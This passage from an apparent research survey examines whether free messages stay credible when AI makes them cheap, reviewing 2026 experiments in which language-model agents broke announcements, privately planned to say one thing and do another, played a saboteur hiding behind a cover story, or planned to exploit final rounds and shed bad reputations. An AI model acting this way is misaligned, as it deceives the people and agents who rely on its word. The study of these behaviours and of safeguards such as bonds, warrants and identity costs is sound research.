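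Readers can make such an adjustment only if they think of it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from Alex. The email was an application for a job as a nanny, a cover letter for a job as a data analyst, feedback from a colleague or a thank-you note from a friend, depending on the group. They then rated Alex on ten traits, including trustworthiness, sincerity and intelligence. Zhu and Molnar averaged the ratings on a scale where zero is the overall average.

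| What readers knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as favourably as those who knew that he had written the email himself. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Even participants who were reminded that AI might have written the email judged him only slightly less favourably. If their impression was a weighted average of the impressions of people who knew he had written it and people who knew AI had, they put the chance that AI had written it at about 19%. The figure was 24% for the nanny's application and 14% for the cover letter.

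Employers on Freelancer.com were less trusting than Zhu and Molnar's readers, who saw a single imaginary email in November 2024. This is probably because the employers had money at stake and could learn from many similar proposals. In practice, choosers have to learn how often each type sends a message, and mimics can benefit in the meantime. Equilibrium models assume that choosers already know this.

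### When AI makes applications more informative

AI can make applications easier to write without reducing what employers learn from them. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, the quality of an application is the sum of the applicant's effort, the applicant's expertise, the boost from AI, and chance. All applicants choose the same effort in equilibrium, so effort doesn't help the employer tell them apart. AI's effect on what employers learn depends on whether experts or novices get the larger boost.

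In one of their illustrations, expertise and chance each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2. Their formulas then imply the following:

| Who gets the larger boost from AI | Share of the variation in expertise that applications explain |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 50% |
| Boost unrelated to expertise | 25% |
| Novices (correlation of −0.7) | 0% |
| Experts (correlation of 0.7) | 66% |

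A boost that is unrelated to expertise acts as extra noise. If novices gain more, AI closes the gap between them and the experts. If experts gain more, the gap widens, and in this example applications become more informative once the correlation exceeds about 0.44. (In principle, novices could gain so much that a brilliant application would identify its writer as a novice, but Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely.)

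In the experiment as a whole, novices seem to have gained slightly more than experts. But among people from countries where English is not the main language, experts gained more, perhaps because they knew the vocabulary of their field and could guide ChatGPT better. For this group, evaluators' squared errors fell in proportional terms when writers used ChatGPT, although evaluators were not clearly more certain. An employer may therefore learn more from AI-assisted letters in one group of applicants and less in another.

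*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models a job market in which workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and employers cannot tell the difference. Employers can still learn every worker's ability, because abler workers produce more from the same effort and need to buy less to reach a given standard. But the weaker workers' purchases raise the standard that abler workers must meet to stand out. Unless AI is very cheap, the ablest workers therefore buy nothing and work harder than they did before AI existed.

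When the submitted work has no value except as a signal, as with a student's essay, no worker gains from access to AI in this equilibrium. As the price of AI approaches zero, people stop making any effort, and no one benefits from standing out anymore. If workers can sell their output elsewhere, however, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work once AI is abundant. A cover letter written for one employer has no value to anyone else, so it is more like the student's essay.

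Easier writing may also help people describe what they want. Galdin and Silbert suggest that in a less crowded market, workers could use language models to say which jobs suit them instead of claiming to be good at everything. Employers' free statements about pay on another freelance website were informative for a similar reason, and making them easier to write would not have given anyone a new motive to lie.

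### The move to costlier evidence

When a message that takes little effort becomes less useful, choosers look for other evidence. The evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment said they would pay 6–9% more for further evidence when a writer had used ChatGPT, or about $2 on top of the usual $37. This evidence was a background check for job applicants and market research for business ideas. They were answering a survey question and did not have to pay. When asked separately what they would prefer to written pitches, people most often chose interviews for hiring and market research for start-ups.

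Employers on Freelancer.com came to value reputation more than tailored proposals. Before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation better reputation on the site was worth about $28 to them, roughly the same as a more tailored proposal. After March 2024 it was worth about $46, three times as much as tailoring. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite similar findings by Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), who estimate that the link between the quality of a cover letter and an employer's response fell by half after an AI writing tool was introduced, while employers gave more weight to work histories.

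Examiners face the same problem. Cetemen and Ozdenoren describe a field experiment at a British university in which examiners failed to detect 94% of AI-written exam answers. They also report that the ACCA, a professional body for accountants, moved its exams to test centres from March 2026, where centres were available, because of concerns about remote exam security.

A work history is hard to fake because it takes years to build, but newcomers don't have one. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers who applied for jobs in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never been hired through the website. A good proposal used to be one of the few ways newcomers could stand out.

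### From ability to trustworthiness

This research concerns ability, effort and experience, and none of it measured whether people who sent a certain message went on to cheat. Zhu and Molnar asked about trustworthiness, but only as one of ten impressions of an imaginary person. A five-star rating on Freelancer.com partly reflects reliability, but a worker who fails to finish a job may have been unable or unwilling to do it. Employers there agree to pay on completion, often in stages, and the website helps to settle disputes, so hiring there is closer to the limited deal than to paying a builder in advance.

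One lesson that does carry over is that a message credible only because it is expensive to fake stops being credible when faking becomes cheap. Suppose the homeowner asks for ten written testimonials. Collecting them costs an honest builder 0.5, and inventing ten convincing ones used to cost a cheat 4.5, more than the 4 he would gain from her trust. If a language model reduces his cost to 0.1, every cheat will send testimonials, and she will go back to offering the limited deal. She could still insist on visiting ten former customers, because a language model cannot supply people for her to visit.

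The size of the effect does not carry over to choosing a partner. Tailored proposals were informative because better workers put more effort into them, but there is no obvious reason why honest people would find writing easier than dishonest people. A fluent letter probably revealed little about honesty even before ChatGPT, so less information was lost when letters became easy to write.

The findings also don't show that free promises have lost their value. A promise such as "I will finish the job" already took almost no effort to write. If people keep it because they would feel guilty about breaking it, or because the listener would punish them, making messages easier to write doesn't directly change either reason. It might indirectly weaken the guilt, though. Charness and Dufwenberg found that a ready-made promise did little to make people behave better, and people may feel no more bound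 by a promise that a language model drafted.

A comparable test could use their trust game, in which people who promised to cooperate did so far more often than the others. Researchers would assign candidates at random to one of three groups:

- Candidates in one group write their own messages.
- Candidates in another can send whatever a language model drafts for them.
- Candidates in the last group also get a draft, but have to copy it out by hand before sending it.

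Every candidate, including those the chooser turns down, would decide what to do if trusted. This would avoid the problem on Freelancer.com, where only hired workers could show how they would behave. The groups would play many rounds with new partners, and everyone would learn the results, giving mimicry time to spread and choosers time to notice it.

If effort makes promises informative, the gap in behavior between people who promise and people who don't should shrink when a language model does the writing, and copying by hand should restore some of the gap. If people keep promises because the words are their own, copying should make no difference. If the gap stays the same in all three groups, neither effort nor authorship can explain why promises are informative.

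## Whether language-model agents do what they say

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words, for example to negotiate a purchase for someone. Such an agent can write an assurance with almost no effort, so the theory of costly signalling gives a chooser no reason to believe it. The other explanations of honest talk might still apply, and a model trained on human writing may also tend to keep promises because people often do. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on this, most of them using games in which a player can gain by breaking its word.

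### Announcements that the experimenters wrote

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games for three to five players. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model was given the rules, an instruction to maximise its payout, the action it had supposedly announced in public, and the other players' announced actions. It then privately chose its action.

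In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, the players agree to split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If five diners all order the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead, compared with $2 if they all order the expensive one. But whatever the others order, a diner gains $3.80 by switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one, because the other four pay most of the extra $6. A diner who promises to order the cheap dish therefore does better by breaking the promise, just as Susan does better by breaking her promise to work hard, even if Roberto believes her.

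On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The benchmark for these figures is how often a model would depart from its announcement if it ignored it. Because the scenarios covered every possible announcement about equally, such a model would depart from it half the time in the three games with two actions and five times in six in the three games with six actions, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly that, and most of the models had rates closer to 66.7% than to zero, the rate for a model that always did what it announced.

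The smaller Qwen3 model was the exception: it always contributed the number of tokens it had announced in the Public Goods game. In this game, each player decides how many of five tokens to put into a shared pool, and does best by keeping them all. The model may have been honest, but it would have made the same contributions if it were merely repeating a number from its prompt.

Many of the departures harmed nobody. In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times their own. A player who has announced 4 when someone else has announced 1 saves $6 by dropping to 1, and the group loses nothing. On average, the models took profitable departures 73% of the time when they were harmless and 38% of the time when they would have hurt the group. This may reflect some restraint, although the two kinds of opportunity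 mostly arose in different games.

Shi and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 departures. For most of the models, more than half of these explanations did not acknowledge breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues infer that the models were maximising payoffs without reflecting on what they had announced. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so the omission is weak evidence about what influenced the models' choices.

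The main limitation is that the experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking their own promises. No one relied on those promises either, because the other players existed only as a line in the prompt. Shi and colleagues chose this design so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. That may not follow, since people in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiments responded differently to ready-made promises than to their own.

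### Announcements that the agents chose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, removed this limitation. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action after seeing any earlier announcements, and then privately chose what to do. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and gave each other trust scores, which they could consult in the next round.

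The share of announcements that an agent broke depended heavily on the game.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 62% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (Weakest Link) | 97% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 99% (El Farol Bar) |

(The paper describes the same model as ranging from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, but those two extremes belong to Claude and Llama respectively.)

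Cheap-talk theory explains part of this pattern. In the Weakest Link game, an agent that expects the others to choose an effort of 5 does best to choose 5 too, because each extra unit earns it $3 and costs $2. Announcing 5 is therefore self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because an agent that plans to make little effort sets the minimum itself and gains nothing by getting the others to work harder. GPT-5.2 and Claude broke the fewest announcements in this game. GPT-5.2 broke the most in the Diner's Dilemma, where a promise to order the cheap dish has neither property.

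Results from the Weakest Link game also suggest how much assigning the announcements mattered in the earlier study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. GPT-5 departed from 83% of its assigned announcements, because it usually did better by matching the lowest effort that anyone else had announced. GPT-5.2 departed from only 15% of the announcements it chose itself. An agent that can choose its announcement has less need to depart from it, though these results come from different models in different conditions.

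Judging by the agents' private plans, most of the broken announcements were deliberate. In the games with the highest breach rates, more than 90% of breaches followed a plan to announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one player must give up a small gain to spare the others a larger loss. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaches there, so it seems to have switched actions after reading the other announcements.

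The planning prompt may have encouraged this. It instructed agents to maximise their outcome, stated that the plan would stay private, and had separate questions about what they would do and what they would announce. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

Agents sometimes made false announcements without trying to exploit anyone. In all-Llama groups, agents broke 98% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned $2.99 each on average, close to the most a whole group can get. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2. A chooser could in principle rely on an agent that always does the opposite of what it announces, just as Rayco could rely on "swordfish" once it knew the code. But if every agent makes the same announcement,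 true or false, she cannot use it to tell them apart.

### Honesty without cooperation

Playing repeated rounds made some announcements more accurate. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all of their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the end. In the Diner's Dilemma, announcements became more accurate in groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude, but never in all-GPT-5.2 groups. In the first round, both models in the mixed groups usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both announced and ordered the expensive dish.

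These agents had become honest without becoming more cooperative. Their payoffs stayed at $2, while the trust scores they gave each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. The homeowner would still benefit from this kind of honesty, because she can safely offer the limited deal to a builder who admits he will keep the money.

Mixing models was costly for Llama. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent averaged $0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged $2.37, and $0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged $2.62. Judging from the payoffs, the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents must have ordered the expensive dish almost every time. Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The gaps in earnings lasted all ten rounds, even though Llama could see after each round what the others had announced and ordered.

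Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which supports this conclusion. But agents in the all-Llama groups ordered the cheap dish even after announcing the expensive one to one another, so belief in announcements cannot be the whole explanation.

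### Steady play

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a more encouraging effect of free messages, but on something other than honesty. In the experiment, 19,200 pairs of agents each played ten rounds of one of four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, in small open versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before each round.

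Agents switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The drop ranged from 83 percentage points for Qwen to 8 for Falcon. Messages clearly made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story that Lorè and colleagues compared.

How steadily an agent plays doesn't show whether it does what it says. An agent that promises to cooperate and then defects in all ten rounds counts as perfectly steady because it never switches. One that alternates between cooperating and defecting is completely honest if it announces each change correctly, even though it switches every round. The paper's main analysis does not compare messages with the actions that followed them.

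Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Much of this increase came from agents no longer switching actions habitually, so it may not show that they used messages to coordinate. Without messages, Qwen and Granite switched more than 90% of the time. They did so even in a game called Harmony, where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so the switching was probably not strategic.

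Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replaying recorded games with different text in place of the partner's message and calculating how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 13 percentage points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7. Qwen's own message, labelled as the partner's, reduced switching as much as the partner's real message did. For Falcon, unrelated text had about the same effect as the real message. Some of the reduction therefore seems to come from having any extra text in the prompt.

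### People playing with an AI partner

In the experiments above, the listener was either another program or nobody. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people at two British university laboratories, most of whom knowingly played with GPT-5.2. Each person played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 points and the other earned none. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

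A promise to cooperate can be self-committing in this game. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains a player 7 points at once. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player loses 13 points in each later round, or an average of 52 in total. But mutual defection is also stable, so the players have to settle on either that or mutual cooperation.

| Chance to chat with the AI | How often people cooperated | Games in which the AI cooperated in the first round | Games in which cooperation broke down |
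|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 98–100% | 64% |
| Once, before each game | 84% | 89–99% | 27% |
| Before every round | 85% | 96–100% | 32% |

One conversation produced almost the whole effect. It worked by changing people's behavior, since the AI nearly always began by cooperating, with or without a chat. When cooperation broke down, the person defected first in at least four cases out of five. People could not know beforehand how the AI would behave, and the conversation seems to have reassured them.

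People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than others did with a human partner. Anwar and Georgalos ran the sessions with AI chat at Lancaster, and the sessions with human partners or no chat at Birmingham. Differences between the two groups of students might explain the 8-point gap, though they are unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chatting.

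The paper also reports that players kept 94–98% of their conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the human participants, but the figures combine messages from people and from the AI. Their separate figures for people imply that the AI wrote about 95% or more of these promises and threats. GPT-5.2 therefore probably kept nearly all of its promises but carried out only about half of its threats.

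The AI's promises were accurate, but an AI that had promised nothing cooperated just as readily at the start, so the promises did not distinguish the two. Every AI partner was also the same model, so people did not have to tell a trustworthy partner from an untrustworthy one. The experiment shows that free talk can help people and an AI settle on cooperation when both can gain from it, but it did not test whether people can use talk to identify a partner who will cheat.

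GPT-5.2 kept nearly all of its promises to people but broke 97% of its announcements to copies of itself in the Diner's Dilemma. The two experiments differed in their payoffs, instructions and number of players, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Knowing which model she was dealing with would therefore not tell the homeowner whether to choose a partnership or the limited deal, which is worth 1 to her. The partnership would be worth about 2.6 if the candidate's assurance held 94% of the time, but −2.8 if it held 3% of the time.

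### Spotting a saboteur

An agent that cannot rely on another's words may still learn from its record. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), the same five agents negotiated 20 projects one after another, deciding questions such as where to build something and how much to spend on it. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail, and it was instructed to give public reasons that fit its cover story. After each negotiation, the agents read the record of proposals, votes and stated reasons and scored one another's trustworthiness. Only these scores carried over to the next project.

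Sarker and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. They focused on Gemini and Grok in their reasoning modes, because DeepSeek and GPT reached agreement nearly every time even without trust scores. In the main version of the experiment, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82% of assessments after five negotiations, even though it gave plausible reasons for its conduct. Saboteurs that ran on Grok were harder to detect than those that ran on Gemini.

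Agents that received scores identifying the saboteur, but no advice on how to use them, did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without scores. A deal that every honest agent could accept might still fail because one of them held out for better terms and the saboteur also voted against it. With explicit instructions on using the scores, Grok's agreement rate rose by as much as 23 percentage points, from 45.5% to 68.5% in one version. Gemini generally gained less, although its scores could be more accurate. Random scores with the same instructions produced no clear improvement, so the information in the scores mattered as well as the advice.

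### Choosing a partner by its words

No agent in these five experiments chooses its partner from several candidates after hearing what each one says. The negotiation comes closest. Agents voted for acceptable proposals 9 to 40 percentage points more often when they trusted the proposing party than when they distrusted it. But they could not replace a party they distrusted, and they based their trust on what parties had done as well as what they had said.

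The difference matters because a promise that every agent makes cannot help the homeowner avoid the agents that will break it, even if most keep it. An experiment on her problem would have to include both trustworthy and untrustworthy agents, have each write its own message, and show choosers only those messages. Competition might also change what agents say, since an agent that sounds less reliable than its rivals would lose the business.

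OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models than the ones in these experiments, but greater ability may not make an agent's announcements more reliable. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the larger Qwen3 model departed from 57% of its announcements and the smaller one from 29%. GPT-5 departed from 64% and GPT-5-nano from 56%. Two model families are too few to establish a trend, but one is plausible. Every model was instructed to maximise its payout, and a more capable model is better at noticing when keeping to its announcement would lower that payout.

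## What could make an artificial agent's free message believable

Suppose the builder negotiates through an AI agent, which tells the homeowner that she can trust him. The message takes almost no effort to write, so she can believe it only if something else keeps the agent from lying. A shared interest can do this only if the builder and the homeowner gain from the same match. A reluctance to lie can do it only if the agent's training produced that reluctance and the homeowner can detect it. A penalty can do it only if the agent keeps the same identity until the penalty is imposed and its owner bears the loss.

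### The owner's interest

The agent's owner, not the agent, gains from a good match. Agents' free messages about fit can therefore be honest for the same reasons as people's. A builder who is too busy for a large job would lose money on it, so an agent that serves him well will say that he is busy.

The agent's instructions also have to match its owner's interest. In the version of the partnership game with an inspector, an untrustworthy builder gets 0.5 from a partnership and 1 from a limited deal, so he would rather admit that he is untrustworthy. But if he has told his agent to win the largest contracts it can, the agent will claim that he is trustworthy. The resulting partnership leaves him 0.5 worse off than the limited deal would, and the homeowner 4 worse off. She therefore needs to know the agent's goal as well as its owner's interest.

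### A trained reluctance to lie

When an agent can gain by cheating, the homeowner has to rely on its disposition or on a penalty. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models four one-shot games in which players can gain by exploiting each other, and told each model to maximise its own points. The newer models defected nearly every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

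Developers could train models to behave better, but Tewolde and colleagues doubt that this would be reliable, because it depends on the goodwill of the companies and users who deploy them. In the partnership game, for example, as long as choosers believe what agents say, an untrustworthy owner gets a payoff of 1 with an agent that refuses to lie and 5 with one that lies. Untrustworthy owners will therefore look for an agent that lies, so an honest model helps the homeowner only if she can tell that the builder is using it.

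Copies of a model share a disposition, so someone choosing a partner can judge a newly started agent by the record of thousands of copies that have already done business. It is harder to judge people this way, because a builder's honesty reveals little about even his brother's. Testers can also expose a model to the same temptation repeatedly. If it keeps its word in all 100 independent tests, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 3%.

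GPT-5.2 treated people differently from its own copies, which suggests that an agent's conduct depends on conditions such as who its partner is. It also depends on the agent's instructions, so a good test result is weak evidence about a copy whose owner has privately told it to cheat.

Records also go out of date, since a service can keep its name while the model behind it changes. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had two generations of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted opponents. The older models mostly behaved in the last round as they had before. The newer models' behaviour ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection in the last round, when the opponent could no longer respond. If the model behind an agent changed in this way, a homeowner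 who had learned to trust the agent over many jobs could lose her final payment.

If she knows roughly how often models change, she can allow for the changes. If a good record makes her 90% sure of an agent and a new model would put her back at 50%, her confidence stays above the necessary two thirds as long as the chance that the model has changed is below about 58%. This assumes that the changes are unrelated to any plan to cheat. An owner who plans to cheat could build up the record with an honest model and then replace it.

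### The price of a new name

A penalty can deter lying even by an agent with no scruples. In the earlier market, where each period was worth 0.9 of the one before, the operator could keep untrustworthy builders honest by permanently barring those she exposed. In that calculation, barred builders could not come back, but an AI agent may be able to return under a new name within seconds.

If new names are free, banning a cheat achieves nothing, because he can return under another. He takes 5 every period, which is worth 50 in total (5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + …), compared with 10 if he always admits what he is. Suppose instead that each new name costs *f* and the operator detects every cheat.

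1. Everyone pays *f* to enter the market, because the operator cannot distinguish a returning cheat from a real newcomer. This first fee does not affect the choice between lying and admitting the truth.
2. A liar takes 5, loses his name and has to buy another next period, and so on. These later fees cost him 0.9*f* + 0.81*f* + …, or 9*f*.
3. Leaving aside the first fee, lying is worth 50 − 9*f*. This is less than 10 if *f* is greater than 40/9, or about 4.4.

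An honest builder pays the fee only once, so a fee of 4.5 reduces his total from 30 to 25.5. If the operator detects only three cheats in five, the fee has to exceed 7.4. A fee above 10 would not be useful, because an untrustworthy builder who planned to admit being untrustworthy would then gain nothing by joining.

Fees also exclude honest people who have little to gain. A builder who wants a single job gets 3 from it and would not pay 4.5 to enter. Friedman and Resnick (2001) raise this objection in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, which studies the same problem among people on the internet. In their model, strangers meet at random, see the history attached to each other's names and play a prisoner's dilemma. If names are free, established players can still sustain cooperation by treating newcomers badly for a while, so that nobody wants to start again under a new name. Friedman and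 Resnick prove that no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than this if a few players are malicious or make mistakes.

Making newcomers wait for income can cost honest ones more than a fee does. Suppose that new names are free but that a newcomer earns nothing for his first few periods. Lying becomes unattractive only when the wait reaches six periods. A cheat then collects his 5 only once every seven periods, which is worth about 9.6 to him when he has just finished waiting. An honest builder who waits six periods for his first partnership ends up with about 15.9 instead of 30.

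Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted body give each person a single identifier for each market, unconnected to their real name, so that they could stay anonymous but could not start again with a new one. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, since one owner can run any number of agents.

Linking agents to their owners would also make exposure more effective. Suppose an untrustworthy owner runs 20 copies, each of which cheats every period with a 5% chance of exposure. If the operator bars them one at a time, lying earns about 34.5 per copy, compared with 10 for honesty. If she bars all 20 as soon as she exposes one, each copy's chance of losing its place rises to 64% per period, and lying earns about 7.4 per copy. But the same rule would let one false accusation bar 20 honest agents.

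Some existing systems offer much less protection. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, has one registry for identities and another for feedback. Its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, and anyone can register. Citing measurements by Xiong and colleagues, *AgentValve* (2026) reports that submitting a feedback record costs a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0042 on BNB Chain, another blockchain. At those prices, submitting positive feedback from a hundred fictitious customers would cost about $5.50 on Ethereum or $0.42 on BNB Chain.

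Even a genuine reputation can tempt an agent to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon its name. A good reputation gives the agent future business to lose, but it also brings larger jobs now, so there is more to steal. Suppose a builder who can do the work earns 3 each period, and a new name costs 4.5. He will not steal 5, because he would gain only 2 more than he would by working honestly, and would pay 4.5 next period for a new name. If his good record brings him a job on which he could steal 8, he would gain 5, which is more than the new name costs, so stealing becomes worthwhile.

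Someone with a good reputation could also sell their name. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which skilled people sell their names to less skilled ones, so a reputation carries less information, but still some. Replacing the model behind an agent's name has much the same effect.

### Bonds and warrants

A bond avoids the identity problem because the candidate hands over the penalty in advance. The builder deposits money with his claim, gets it back if he does the work and forfeits it if he cheats. A cheat gains 4 from a partnership, so if the operator is certain to catch him, a bond of more than 4 deters him even if he never uses the same name twice.

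If the forfeited bond goes to the homeowner, it also protects her. A bond of 4 raises her payoff from −3 to 1 when she hires a cheat. That equals her payoff from the limited deal, so she no longer needs to know whether the builder is honest. An honest builder only has his money tied up, which costs him 0.4 per job if he gets the bond of 4 back one period later. Gatta and colleagues note the same trade-off in their model, where a larger stake discourages cheating but makes honest work more expensive.

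Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, apply this idea to a simulated online market. Sellers choose whether to produce high or low quality and whether to advertise it truthfully. They can also back a claim of high quality with a warrant, an $8 deposit. A buyer who receives something worse can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
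|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high, no warrant | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high, warranted and challenged | −$2 | $3 |

In theory, a seller who gives a warrant does best to be honest if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Lei and colleagues show that there is then a separating equilibrium, in which buyers pay for high quality only when the seller gives a warrant, and only honest sellers give one. They also consider letting sellers tell one another whether they plan to be truthful or deceptive. Because these announcements are free and non-binding, in theory they should not affect conduct, while the warrants should.

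The main experiments do not test that contrast. They compare markets that have only customer ratings with markets that also have warrants, using ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers for ten rounds. These are the averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality goods sold as high quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
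| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell from about 13% of the total without warrants to 3% with them. The theory does not fully explain either figure. Buyers bought everything on offer, so without warrants a seller should have cheated on every sale. When warrants were available, he should have kept cheating and not attached one. The sellers may have been reluctant to cheat, or worried about losing customers because their instructions warned that some goods might go unsold.

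Lei and colleagues also questioned the sellers in the ratings-only markets about their plans. They found that in every case the seller intended to exploit the final round, and in 63% of cases the seller intended to discard a bad record by re-entering the market. In further runs, sellers heard news of financial trouble. Warrants almost eliminated deception when the trouble was debt or higher platform fees, but when it was a price war there were still eight deceptive sales per run, compared with about ten without warrants. These details are less certain than the overall improvement because the study used one model and five runs per condition.

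A warranted claim, like one that carries a fine if it is false, is not cheap talk. It comes close to Lachmann and colleagues' ideal of a signal that harms only liars.

### Spending computation

An agent could instead try to show good faith by using a lot of computation, for example on a long analysis of the homeowner's plans. In a single encounter, this fails for the same reason as any other signal that both types can send equally easily.

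Demanding a costly analysis could work in a lasting relationship, where an equal cost between 4 and 10 separated the types in the earlier example. But if the cheat owns a data centre and pays half as much for computation, an analysis that costs the honest candidate 5 costs the cheat only 2.5, so he will send it too. The homeowner would have to demand one that costs honest candidates at least 8. If the honest candidate pays more than 2.5 times as much as the cheat, no amount separates them, because any analysis expensive enough to deter the cheat would cost the honest candidate more than it would gain him. Forfeiting a dollar, by contrast, costs both of them a dollar, although an honest candidate with little cash may be unable to post a bond.

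### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to get cooperation from agents that would otherwise defect. The agents did not exchange promises. They played the same four games under these arrangements:

- **Repetition:** The same agents keep meeting and can see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Agents change partners every round and can see their new partner's recent conduct. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
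- **Mediation:** Agents can let a mediator act for them. Everyone knows its plan in advance, which might be to cooperate if all the players delegate and to defect otherwise.
- **Contract:** Agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support full cooperation among selfish players if repetition and reputation games are likely enough to continue and reputations include the fuller information. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium in these games, so the theorem does not predict what agents will do. In the experiments, the arrangements differed greatly. The scores below range from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation.

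| Arrangement | Average score | Score after better-paid models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's conduct only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. This drives out the few cooperative models when there is no arrangement to support cooperation, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it drives out the models that fail to cooperate when cooperating would earn them more.

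Reputation worked poorly because agents did not reward good conduct. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. In Friedman and Resnick's model, by contrast, players distrust newcomers. Agents' preference for partners with no record would give even a well-behaved agent a reason to change its name. Showing agents a longer history also made reputation less effective. Each combination of models and game ran only three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than the results for any single pairing.

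Other models may use reputations differently. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, an opponent's stated reputation influenced GPT-4o much more than it influenced Claude 3.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small open models and found that a reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more willing to reciprocate. The prospect of losing future business may therefore deter an agent only if its instructions tell it to consider the future.

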